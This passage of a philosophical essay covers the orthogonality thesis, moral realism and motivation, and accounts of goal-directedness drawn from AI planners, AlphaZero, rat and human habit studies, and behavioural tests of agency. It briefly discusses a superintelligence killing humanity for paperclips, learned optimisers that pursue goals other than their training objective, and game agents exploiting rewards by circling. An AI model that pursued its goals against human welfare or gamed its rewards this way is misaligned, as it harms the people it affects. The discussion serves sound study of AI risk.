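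The critic is right if Marian still intends to paint the wall at that moment, because she then intends an end but not a means she believes is necessary. If she drops the intention as she decides, however, she is never incoherent, since people can satisfy a wide-scope requirement by giving up the end. Southan and colleagues are therefore right that coherence alone doesn't require anyone to keep a goal. But an agent that maximises expected utility by its present preferences would press the button. Southan says in the discussion that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it, and that the argument doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals. The argument therefore doesn't undermine Häggström's prediction about a paperclip maximiser.

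### What a Go player could know

To show how strange the standard argument is, Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go program and list fourteen thoughts it might have. They say the argument implies that the program could have only four of them, including that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances. It would be unable to have the other ten, including that it is responsible for its actions, that world domination may involve suffering, that, other things being equal, it is better to keep a promise than to break it, and that some goals are better than others.

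Häggström replies by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that a person can, but its greater intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström thinks the same applies to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To an agent that cares only about Go, negative utility means fewer wins, so the claim is false if the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged.

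This underestimates what the machine could know. Müller and Cannon don't use "utility" to mean wins at Go, and a machine that can predict what people will do could surely work out what they mean. Häggström also considers more definite versions of the claim, such as that killing everyone would lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He accepts that the machine could see this is true, but says it would respond, in effect, "Yes, but so what". Some of the other thoughts are hardly moral at all. For example, it is a fact about people that world domination may involve suffering, and a machine planning to dominate them would need to know how they would react.

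The two sides therefore disagree about fewer of the listed thoughts than it seems. The machine could learn what people value and what harms them. The remaining thought is that some goals are better than others regardless of anyone's preferences. If no goal is better in that sense, the machine hasn't missed anything by not thinking so.

Müller and Cannon recognise that this would save the orthogonality thesis, but argue that its defenders then couldn't even discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts that objective moral truths exist and still discusses ethics almost every day. People can also work to prevent extinction because they care about humanity, whether or not every possible mind would have reason to agree.

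### If there are moral truths

Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, wouldn't on its own make the machine abandon its goal of making paperclips. Häggström says that would also require any sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to learn the moral truth, and that knowledge to compel it to act accordingly. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order and accepts that, if true, they would defeat most of his argument.

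*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will come to share moral values, and that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow them whatever its designers want. But if being a genuine moral agent includes being moved by moral truths, the argument doesn't establish whether a superintelligence would be one.

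Müller and Cannon also consider a machine that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it. They say that anyone relying on this possibility would need to defend it, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung argues that this misreads the thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write better ethics papers than any philosopher even if its only final goal is to make paperclips. Dung is right on this point, because Bostrom's thesis doesn't deny that intelligent agents can reflect on their goals, so it doesn't have to exclude any of the fourteen thoughts.

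The question then is whether moral knowledge brings motivation with it. Moral internalists hold that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung expects realists to be less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also limit their claim to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or allow that other motives can defeat the motivation.

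Dung argues that even the strong form of internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Suppose a machine states that killing is wrong, explains why, and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An internalist would say that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but not that its behaviour is impossible. Internalists say the same of amoralists, people who seem to understand morality very well but don't care about it. The machine would be just as dangerous whether or not its statement counted as a sincere judgement.

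Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Humean view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire would support his thesis, but he doesn't need it. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. Korsgaard might call such an agent irrational, but that wouldn't make it worse at achieving its goals, such as producing paperclips.

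A defender of Müller and Cannon could reply that a machine without this faculty isn't generally intelligent. That would make it true by definition that every general intelligence can fully understand morality. But people could still build machines without the faculty, and calling them something else wouldn't make them less dangerous. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) proposes clearer terms, using "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for governing that pursuit. We don't yet know whether machines that acquired one would also acquire the other.

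Even a machine that judged its ends might not spare humanity. In Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk*, the philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an artificial general intelligence would be free to reject any values people gave it, including any good ones. And if morality means maximizing pleasure, a moral superintelligence might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has considered this possibility, and Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

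### Evidence from evolution and training

The thesis could be true of possible minds in general but have little bearing on the ones people will build. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that learning to respond to moral considerations may be closely tied to learning to respond to evidence. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This gives good reason to think learners need some values to direct their attention. But a paperclip maximiser would also have such values, since it would want to learn about steel, factories and anyone likely to interfere.

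Dung says that a critic would need to show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities without particular final goals. Reinforcement learning suggests that abilities don't depend on goals in this way, because developers specify the reward that a system learns to maximise and can choose almost any reward, including a senseless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. These programs have narrow abilities, however, and Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce competence across complex real-world tasks.

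In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward its environment provides. Müller and Cannon note that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. AIXI therefore shows that skill across an enormous range of environments doesn't by definition include judging one's ends. But it needs unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show what more practical machines would be like.

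Language models seem to be better evidence, since they have broad abilities and often make sound moral judgements. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on dilemmas from science fiction, concludes that progress towards general intelligence naturally brings common sense, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But a paperclip maximiser could also say what a fictional robot ought to do. Developers also train models to behave well, so their good behaviour wouldn't show what intelligence produces on its own.

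Moral understanding can still make a machine safer if it already has the goal of doing what people ask. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that language models' grasp of morality makes them much less prone to exploit mistakes in how people state their goals. The understanding serves as a means, because it helps the model find out what people want. This makes the version of the paperclip story in which a machine misunderstands a careless instruction less plausible, but it doesn't affect the version in which the machine understands what people want and doesn't care about it.

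The argument for existential risk also doesn't need the claim that an intelligent system could have any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more weakly, saying that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or the moral good. This is enough to show that intelligence alone doesn't make a system safe, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Häggström gives the Tall Order some chance of being true, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

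To settle the dispute, we would need to know whether some truth about ends motivates every agent that understands it. Nobody can test this if "understanding" is defined to include being motivated, because any unmotivated agent would then count as not having understood. Understanding needs a separate test, such as whether the agent can explain the truth, apply it to new cases and answer objections. A single agent that passed this test and remained unmotivated would refute the claim that the truth motivates every agent that understands it. Amoralists seem to be such agents, if philosophers' descriptions of them are accurate.

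A weaker claim, that reflection usually leads intelligent agents towards the same goals, would be easier to investigate. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that a machine's goal could be pictured as a point moving over time through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis holds, the point could settle almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it could settle only at the goal that morality prescribes. There might also be a few points where it could settle. Researchers could train systems of increasing ability to pursue different goals, let them reflect and modify themselves, and see whether their behaviour converged. They would have to keep the systems from learning a shared morality from human writing, since convergence would then show only that the systems had learned from the same texts.

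## Search over outcomes as what makes a system goal-directed

Researchers would need a way to tell that a system has a goal before they could find out whether intelligent systems converge on the same goals. On one common view, a system has a goal if it predicts the outcomes of its actions and picks the actions whose outcomes it ranks highest. The essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* holds that AI is intelligent because it does this, searching over "a space of action–outcome pairs (or behavioural policies)" and selecting whatever looks best for its goal.

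### Predicting, ranking, searching and acting

A goal-directed system, on this view, does four things:

1. It predicts the outcomes of actions it could take.
2. It ranks those outcomes.
3. It searches for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high.
4. It carries out the best action it has found.

The first three form a loop. A traveller who has to catch a flight considers walking to the airport, predicts that she would miss the flight, and rejects the idea. She then considers the train, predicts that she would probably make it, and keeps that as the best option so far. She repeats the process with a taxi, and stops when she runs out of ideas or time.

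The argument for the view is that her action depends on the outcome she predicts. She might act differently if either her predictions or her ranking of the outcomes changed while the other stayed the same. So the predicted outcome explains the action, and it is literally true that she takes the train *in order to* catch the flight. The explanation refers to the predicted outcome because a future event can't cause a present action. If the airline has cancelled the flight without her knowing, she still takes the train in order to catch it.

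The argument only requires that the traveler would switch if another option became better by her own ranking and predictions. With the fares and chances used earlier, the train remains the better choice until the flight is worth more than 150 to her, so raising the flight's value from 100 to 120 doesn't change her choice.

Arbital describes consequentialist reasoning in much the same way but doesn't list search as a separate part. There is some reason not to require it. If the traveller wants to be at the airport at five and the journey takes forty minutes, she can subtract and leave at twenty past four without generating and comparing candidate times. Her departure still depends on what she wants and what she predicts. Prediction and ranking therefore explain most of what makes a system goal-directed. Search matters because most problems have far too many possible actions and no formula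 for finding the best one.

The view also explains how a system can succeed at something it has never done. A traveller in an unfamiliar city has no routine for getting to its airport, but she can look at a map, imagine several routes and choose one.

### A stored habit of taking the train

A second traveller has caught this flight every month for years and goes to the station without thinking about it. The table shows the expected utility of each option and what each traveller does, on a usual day and after three changes.

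| Situation | Train | Taxi | Stay home | Forecasting traveller | Habitual traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 80 | 75 | 0 | Train | Train |
| She learns that the train is late | 20 | 75 | 0 | Taxi | Train |
| The flight becomes worth 200 | 165 | 170 | 0 | Taxi | Train |
| The wedding she is flying to is off | −5 | −20 | 0 | Stays home | Train |

On a usual day, an observer couldn't tell the two travellers apart. The second row changes a prediction and the last two change the ranking, and only the forecasting traveller responds to these changes. Past outcomes help explain the other traveller's behaviour, because she formed the habit when the train got her to her flights. But nothing she expects to happen today explains why she is on the train when there is no wedding to go to.

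Habits like this do take over in real life. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, quotes a diary-study participant who meant to get the car out but stopped on the back porch on the way to the garage and put on boots and a gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden.

The test has a weakness, because the habitual traveller might have a more detailed habit, such as taking the train unless the board shows that it is late. She would then switch to the taxi in the second row without forecasting anything. A long enough list of rules could get every row right, just as a large enough table could store AIXI's actions. A good test therefore uses a change that the system's stored rules are unlikely to cover. Such tests cannot rule out stored rules completely, but each unexpected change that the system handles well makes them a less plausible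 explanation.

### Means-ends analysis in the General Problem Solver

In a computer program, one can inspect the predicting, ranking and searching directly. Geffner's *Selecting Actions and Making Decisions* calls Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver the first AI planner, and notes that they introduced it as a psychological theory. Like the parent whose car needed a battery, the program picks steps that reduce the difference between its current state and its goal, and makes any unmet precondition a subgoal.

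*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a trace of the program working on a problem in logic. The task is to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" using a fixed set of rules. The program goes through these steps:

1. The two halves are in the wrong order, so it applies a rule that swaps the sides of an "and". This gives "(if not-P then Q) and R".
2. The right half now matches. The left half has an "if" where the target has an "or", so the program considers a rule for rewriting "or" statements. That rule can't be applied until the "if" has gone. The program makes removing it a subgoal, sees that this is no easier than the problem it started with, and gives up on the rule.
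3. It tries another rule, which turns "if A then B" into "not-A or B". The two negations cancel, leaving "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is wrong. It swaps them and gets "(Q or P) and R", which is the target.

The program works out what each rule would produce, prefers results that are closer to the target, and drops an approach that isn't helping. Its goal also explains what it does, since it would have stopped after the third step if the target had been "(P or Q) and R".

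Reducing the most obvious difference can be a poor guide, though. A traveller may have to walk away from the airport to reach the station. Later planners use a heuristic function, which estimates how far any given state is from the goal. Geffner illustrates this with the shortest route from Los Angeles to New York. Dijkstra's algorithm, which has no such estimate, works outwards from the start, so it finds the best route to Mexico City before it reaches New York. People reading a map don't look for a route to Mexico City, and neither does a search that adds the straight-line distance still to go to the distance already covered. Mexico City is roughly 3,000 km from Los Angeles by road and another 3,400 km from New York in a straight line. Any route through it must therefore be at least 6,400 km long, while the direct route is about 4,500 km. The search can ignore Mexico City and still find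 the shortest route, because the straight-line distance is never longer than the distance by road.

Most problems have no map from which to read the distance to the goal, so planners estimate it by solving an easier version of the problem. A common method is to ignore anything that actions use up or undo. Kenny, for example, had to bake both bread and cake. In the easier version, baking the giant loaf uses no flour, so the planner estimates that he needs two actions, one for the bread and one for the cake. In fact he also has to buy more flour. The estimate is too low, but it correctly shows that baking the bread brings Kenny closer to his goal. The planner still checks its finished plan against the real effects of each action, including the flour used. Geffner regards such estimates as probably the first fast and robust way of doing means-ends analysis in complex problems.

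### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which guides which moves to consider, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The program uses both to search a tree of possible continuations. It follows a line of moves from the present position until it reaches a position it hasn't examined, gets the network's value for it, and uses this to update the average value of every move along the line. Then it starts again from the present position.

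At each position on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest total of

average value + *c* × proposal × √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *N* is the number of times it has searched onwards from this position, *n* is how many of those searches began with the move in question, and *c* is a constant. The second part of the sum favours moves that the network proposes and the search has hardly examined. It shrinks as *n* grows, so after many searches the average value decides.

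Suppose *c* is 1, values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the program has searched 16 times from the current position. Move A has a proposal of 0.7, and 12 searches have given it an average value of 0.45. Move B has a proposal of 0.3, and 4 searches have given it an average of 0.60. A's total is 0.45 + 0.7 × 4/13 ≈ 0.67 and B's is 0.60 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.84, so the program searches B next, even though the network gave A the higher proposal. If four more searches of B turn up a strong reply and its average falls to 0.35, B's total drops to about 0.50 while A's rises slightly to 0.69, and the program goes back to A. When its time is up, it plays the move it has searched most.

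During training, the network learns to propose the moves that the search favored and to predict the game's winner. Better proposals make the next search more efficient, and that search gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it can calculate exactly which position follows from a move. Its successor, MuZero, searches without using these rules. It learns from experience to predict what matters for choosing well, namely the rewards, values and promising moves that would follow a sequence of imagined actions, without having to predict what the board or screen would look like. This allowed DeepMind to use the same method for both board games and Atari video games.

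Both programs predict, rank, search and act, but their rankings are partly stored. Few searches in the opening reach the end of the game, so AlphaZero relies on values that summarise how earlier games from similar positions turned out. If someone changed the scoring so that the player who gets checkmated wins, but didn't retrain the network, the program would still seek positions in the opening that used to lead to victory. Near the end of a game, its search would reach final positions, and it would start choosing moves that lead to the new winning outcome. It would behave like the forecasting traveller where its search could reach the end of the game, and like the habitual one elsewhere. Goal-directedness in this sense can therefore be a matter of degree, depending on how much of the ranking the system works out afresh.

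### Search that happens before the agent acts

The search over "behavioural policies" in the essay on instrumental reasoning could be either of two quite different processes. The agent may compare policies itself, as the traveller did when she considered four ways of using the station board. Or a designer, a training process or evolution may select the policy that the agent then follows.

Suppose a designer compares the traveller's four policies and builds a robot that follows the best one, taking the train if it is on time and a taxi if it is late. The robot does as well as the traveller, with an expected utility of 91. But it contains only those two rules, because the designer has already done the forecasting and comparing.

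Now a free bus starts running. It always reaches the airport in time, so it is worth 100. A traveller who hears about the bus will take it. The robot may receive the same announcement, but none of its rules use it, so the robot carries on as before until the designer does a new search.

Geffner similarly distinguishes finding solutions from executing them. Some researchers have written solutions by hand into the programs that control mobile robots, and evolution may have built similar ones into animal brains. Executing such solutions can be difficult, but AI planning is about finding them.

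Arbital's term for systems like the robot is pseudoconsequentialist. They behave to some extent as if they chose actions for their results, but they don't forecast those results. A rat that has learned a maze may just repeat the turns that led to food last time, which works as long as the maze stays the same. Natural selection is pseudoconsequentialist too. It has shaped whole organisms around reproduction without any model of the future, and it didn't immediately adjust when humans began to use birth control. Human genes are still the ones that spread under past conditions.

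Training usually scores only results, so it can produce a policy that doesn't search. If a stored reaction and a careful forecast lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same score, and the stored reaction is often quicker and simpler. When situations vary too much for stored reactions to cover them, a policy that works out what to do in each one may be more compact than a list of all the answers. Training, which is itself a search over policies, may then find one that searches.

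In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues use the term mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser, for an optimiser that is itself produced by optimisation. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because, although people have optimised it to keep water in a bottle, it doesn't search for ways of doing so. Humans do search in this way, and they are the standard example of a searcher produced by search. Arbital also uses this example, and suggests that optimising a machine hard enough might produce a searcher too. Researchers have since found signs of planning inside some trained networks.

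A learned optimiser may search for something other than what its training rewarded. People usually use contraception because they know it prevents pregnancy. They are choosing means by predicted outcomes, but their ends differ from the "end" of natural selection. So a system that stops producing the results it was trained to produce may be failing to search, like the robot that ignores the bus, or it may be searching competently for something else.

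A third possibility is that the system searches with outdated predictions. If the rules of chess changed, MuZero would keep searching with its model of the old game until it had learned the new one. AlphaZero, given the new rules, would predict the new positions correctly at once, although its value estimates would still come from the old game. Failure in a changed environment is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't search. The evidence is much stronger if the system had the information it needed and still didn't use it.

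Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, draws a related distinction between selection and control. A selection process can generate many candidates, evaluate each and keep the best. A controller, such as a missile's guidance system, has only one attempt and must adjust as it goes. AlphaZero combines the two, since it selects among thousands of simulated continuations to control one real game. Training is also a selection process, but the policy it selects may be a controller that never compares alternatives.

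Frequent correction can make up for poor predictions. Geffner describes FF-Replan, a program that won a 2004 planning competition in which actions had uncertain results. It ignored the probabilities, planned as if every action would work, and made a new plan after each step. If a block slipped from a robot's grip, the next plan would include picking it up. The program's forecasts were often wrong, but it still chose its actions based on the outcomes it predicted.

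### Rats and a food they no longer want

Psychologists were testing for this difference in animals long before these programs existed. A hungry rat might press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever triggers a response that food has strengthened in the past. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, so experimenters have to change something to tell them apart.

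In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then taught the rats to dislike one of the foods by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate it, which made them feel sick. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

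Withholding food during the test is essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned directly that pressing the lever led to something nasty. Without food, they could only combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. According to Nelson, the rats had earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at about one for every nine presses, or roughly 500 presses in all. When the food they had worked for became disgusting, they adjusted as the forecasting traveller did when the wedding was called off, and pressed less.

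Adams then investigated whether more training would turn the action into a habit. Nelson describes the results, which he published in 1982:

| Training | Did rats press less once they disliked the food? |
|---|---|
| 100 presses, all rewarded | Yes |
| 500 presses, all rewarded | No |
| 500 presses, 100 rewarded, over 2 days | Yes |
| 500 presses, 100 rewarded, over 10 days | No |

The rats in the second row had learned to dislike the food, since they pressed less once the lever began to deliver it again, but they hadn't used that knowledge while the lever delivered nothing. This failure became known as the overtraining effect. The number of presses can't be the whole explanation, because the rats in the last three rows all pressed 500 times. In a further experiment, rats that received many extra pellets without pressing for them also failed to adjust, so exposure to the food also seems to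 matter.

The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses faster earns more. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams gave rats the same number of rewards on each kind of schedule. Those on the ratio schedule pressed less after the food lost its value, but those on the interval schedule didn't. One explanation is that habits form when a rat no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets.

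Other rats stayed goal-directed through very long training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes rats that could earn food only while a tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, they still pressed less when they no longer liked the food. Without a tone, about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit. Only about half of the tones in those 66 sessions had brought food. When every tone did, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to their behavior once its reward is predictable.

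Brain studies show that the difference between goal-directed action and habit is more than a way of describing behaviour. Nelson reports that damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, leaves the rat goal-directed after training that would normally create a habit. Damage to a neighbouring part has the opposite effect. In another experiment, researchers temporarily shut down a small region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, and the rats began to take the food's value into account again. They must have still known what the lever did, even while that knowledge had no influence on their pressing. For the four-part account, this means a system may be able to predict and rank an outcome without acting for its sake.

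These experiments are good evidence that rats predict and evaluate outcomes, but weaker evidence that they search. A rat with one lever could connect pressing with the food and the food with disgust, then lose interest in pressing without considering any alternative.

### The search for habits in people

If practice turns actions into habits in rats, it should be possible to show the same in people. Only one published experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had done so when de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). De Wit's team reported five attempts of its own, with 304 participants in total.

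| Experiment | People | Less training | More training | Reward or threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Electric shock |
| 1B | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Loud noise |
| 2 | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Coins worth points |
| 3A | 64 | 1 day | 3 days | Snacks |
| 3B | 51 | 1 day | 3 days | Snacks |

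In the first experiment, a square on the left of a screen signaled a coming shock to the left wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing a left foot pedal in time. The right side worked the same way. After training, the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that they would get no more shocks there. The rate of correct presses then fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 for the other, whereas people acting out of habit would have kept pressing both pedals. The group with more training didn't differ reliably from the group with less.

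Experiments 3A and 3B repeated the study by Tricomi and colleagues as closely as possible. In 3A, people pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips and then ate one of the two until they wanted no more. The one-day group had pressed about 1,900 times on average and the three-day group about 8,600 times. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, by similar amounts.

None of the five experiments found the overtraining effect, though some provide stronger evidence against it than others. The data from experiments 2 and 3A favour the absence of an effect by a factor of about four, while those from 1A and 1B are close to neutral. In 1B, the group with 48 trials seemed less sensitive to the change than the group with 4, but the group with 96 trials didn't, which is hard to explain if training was responsible.

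Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to reproduce the result. They proposed that most people had already formed a habit after a single day, so further training could add little. Their evidence was that most participants hadn't changed their behaviour much when a snack lost its appeal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snack hadn't really lost its appeal. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned, and they might have wanted some for later.

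Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, then told participants that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Among 107 people, the amount of training again made no difference to how much more they cut back on the item that now cost them money. A statistical analysis sorted participants into a group that clearly adjusted and a group that adjusted less. The first group included 77% of those who had trained for three days and 56% of those who had trained for one, the reverse of the overtraining effect. People who still rated the costly item as fairly pleasant also tended to adjust less, and the older data from Pool's and Gera's teams showed a similar pattern. An unchanged action is a sign of habit only if the person's ranking of the outcomes has changed, and at least some of the apparent habits were probably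 people pursuing something they still wanted.

Another standard test makes a response prevent a reward that it used to produce. People acting out of habit should keep responding. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits with this method.

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) does report the effect in people. It moved the experiment from the laboratory to a game on participants' phones, and found that longer training made people less sensitive to a loss of value. This suggests that habits may need everyday settings to form. However, the people who played most were more likely to stay goal-directed, despite their extra practice and rewards. The study also measured how far each person relied on model-free learning, which means repeating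 whatever has been rewarded without predicting what will follow. Researchers usually equate this with habit, but in an exploratory analysis it was associated with goal-directed behaviour.

The failures don't undermine the distinction between forecasting and habit, because the same experiments show people dropping an action as soon as they stop wanting its outcome. But they do cast doubt on the idea that repetition alone stops people from forecasting. Someone who has just eaten as many M&Ms as they want has good reason to think about what pressing the M&M key will get them, and several thousand earlier key presses don't seem to prevent that.

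## Goal-directedness as a pattern in behaviour

Someone playing chess against AlphaZero can anticipate its moves by assuming that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will find a good move. The player doesn't need to know that AlphaZero searches, and knowing this would help less than those assumptions. One rival to the search view holds that a system is goal-directed if and only if people can predict what it does by treating it as pursuing a goal, whatever goes on inside it.

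### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. His instructions, quoted in the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, are to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will further its goals in light of its beliefs. A friend who knows that the traveller is flying to a wedding, and that she has just read that her train is late, can predict without knowing anything about her brain that she will take a taxi.

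Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of, and with the design stance, which means assuming that it will do what someone built it to do. All three can apply to the same object, but they aren't equally useful. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but treating the stone as wanting to reach the ground doesn't.

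Dennett argued that when we attribute goals to people, we pick out patterns in their behaviour that are "perfectly objective", even if successful prediction is all it takes to have goals. *The intentional stance*, a set of university notes, reproduces his argument. He imagined Martians who could predict the future of the human race from physics alone, without ever thinking of people as wanting anything. Human goals might then seem to exist only for observers who can't do the physics, but Dennett thought the Martians would be missing those patterns. They could foresee every turn of the traveller's taxi, but they couldn't express what the taxi ride has in common with the train journey she would otherwise have made.

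### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually picks the best action for that goal. An observer who starts out thinking the two kinds of description equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

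P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the average probability that the agents under consideration would behave in this way, and *D* is the same average for the devices.

To test this, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these, and four possible moves for each, so there are more than 10^14 possible devices. An agent had one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. Devices and agents could both make mistakes. The odds in this table follow from the probabilities the paper reports.

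| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. The odds also depend on which agents the observer considers. Running in circles looks like a device's behaviour partly because none of the four goals was to run in circles. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description was better if agents had to keep one goal throughout, but the agent description was much better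 once they could occasionally switch.

A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "turn on the heating when the room is colder than the setting" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, is a clearer case. It plays Go at a high level even without tree search. Describing it as a device would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. Orseau and colleagues conclude that there may be strong reason to take the intentional stance towards a system that only reacts. On the search view, the network alone would hardly count as goal-directed.

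If the observer prefers whichever description is shorter, the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most a fixed number of bits. This is because a device's rule can itself contain a planning program, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by including that program. To address this, Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting how long a description takes to run, which penalises such a device for all its planning.

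### Systems that would act differently

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so the method could wrongly classify it as an agent. The method also works poorly for very simple choices, because a single decision to go left or right is already so short that a goal can't describe it more briefly.

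Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slides the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. Left would become the better choice if the experimenters either started putting the cheese there nine times in ten or changed the ice so that the mouse slid the wrong way three quarters of the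 time, but not if they did both. If the mouse switches to going left once it has had time to learn about one of these changes, that is good evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

Experiments of this kind can also distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. The mouse adapts to the ice because the ice affects where it ends up, and where it ends up affects whether it eats. If the experimenters hand out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, it no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means to eating. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally after every change. Real animals often don't choose optimally. The overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike, for example, would fail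 the test, at least for lever pressing.

A thermostat also fails this test. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Likewise, a trained AI policy that no longer learns generally counts as an agent under their definition only when combined with its training process.

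### A measure in bits

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of degree. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that function.

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork and can see which path leads to cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A clumsy mouse may also want cheese, so the measure needs a model of expected behaviour at each level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that performs at that level, which adds no assumptions about the mouse beyond its goal and competence. In this example, there is one such policy for each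 probability of taking the path to the cheese.

The measure finds the model policy that predicts the system best and compares its predictions with random guessing:

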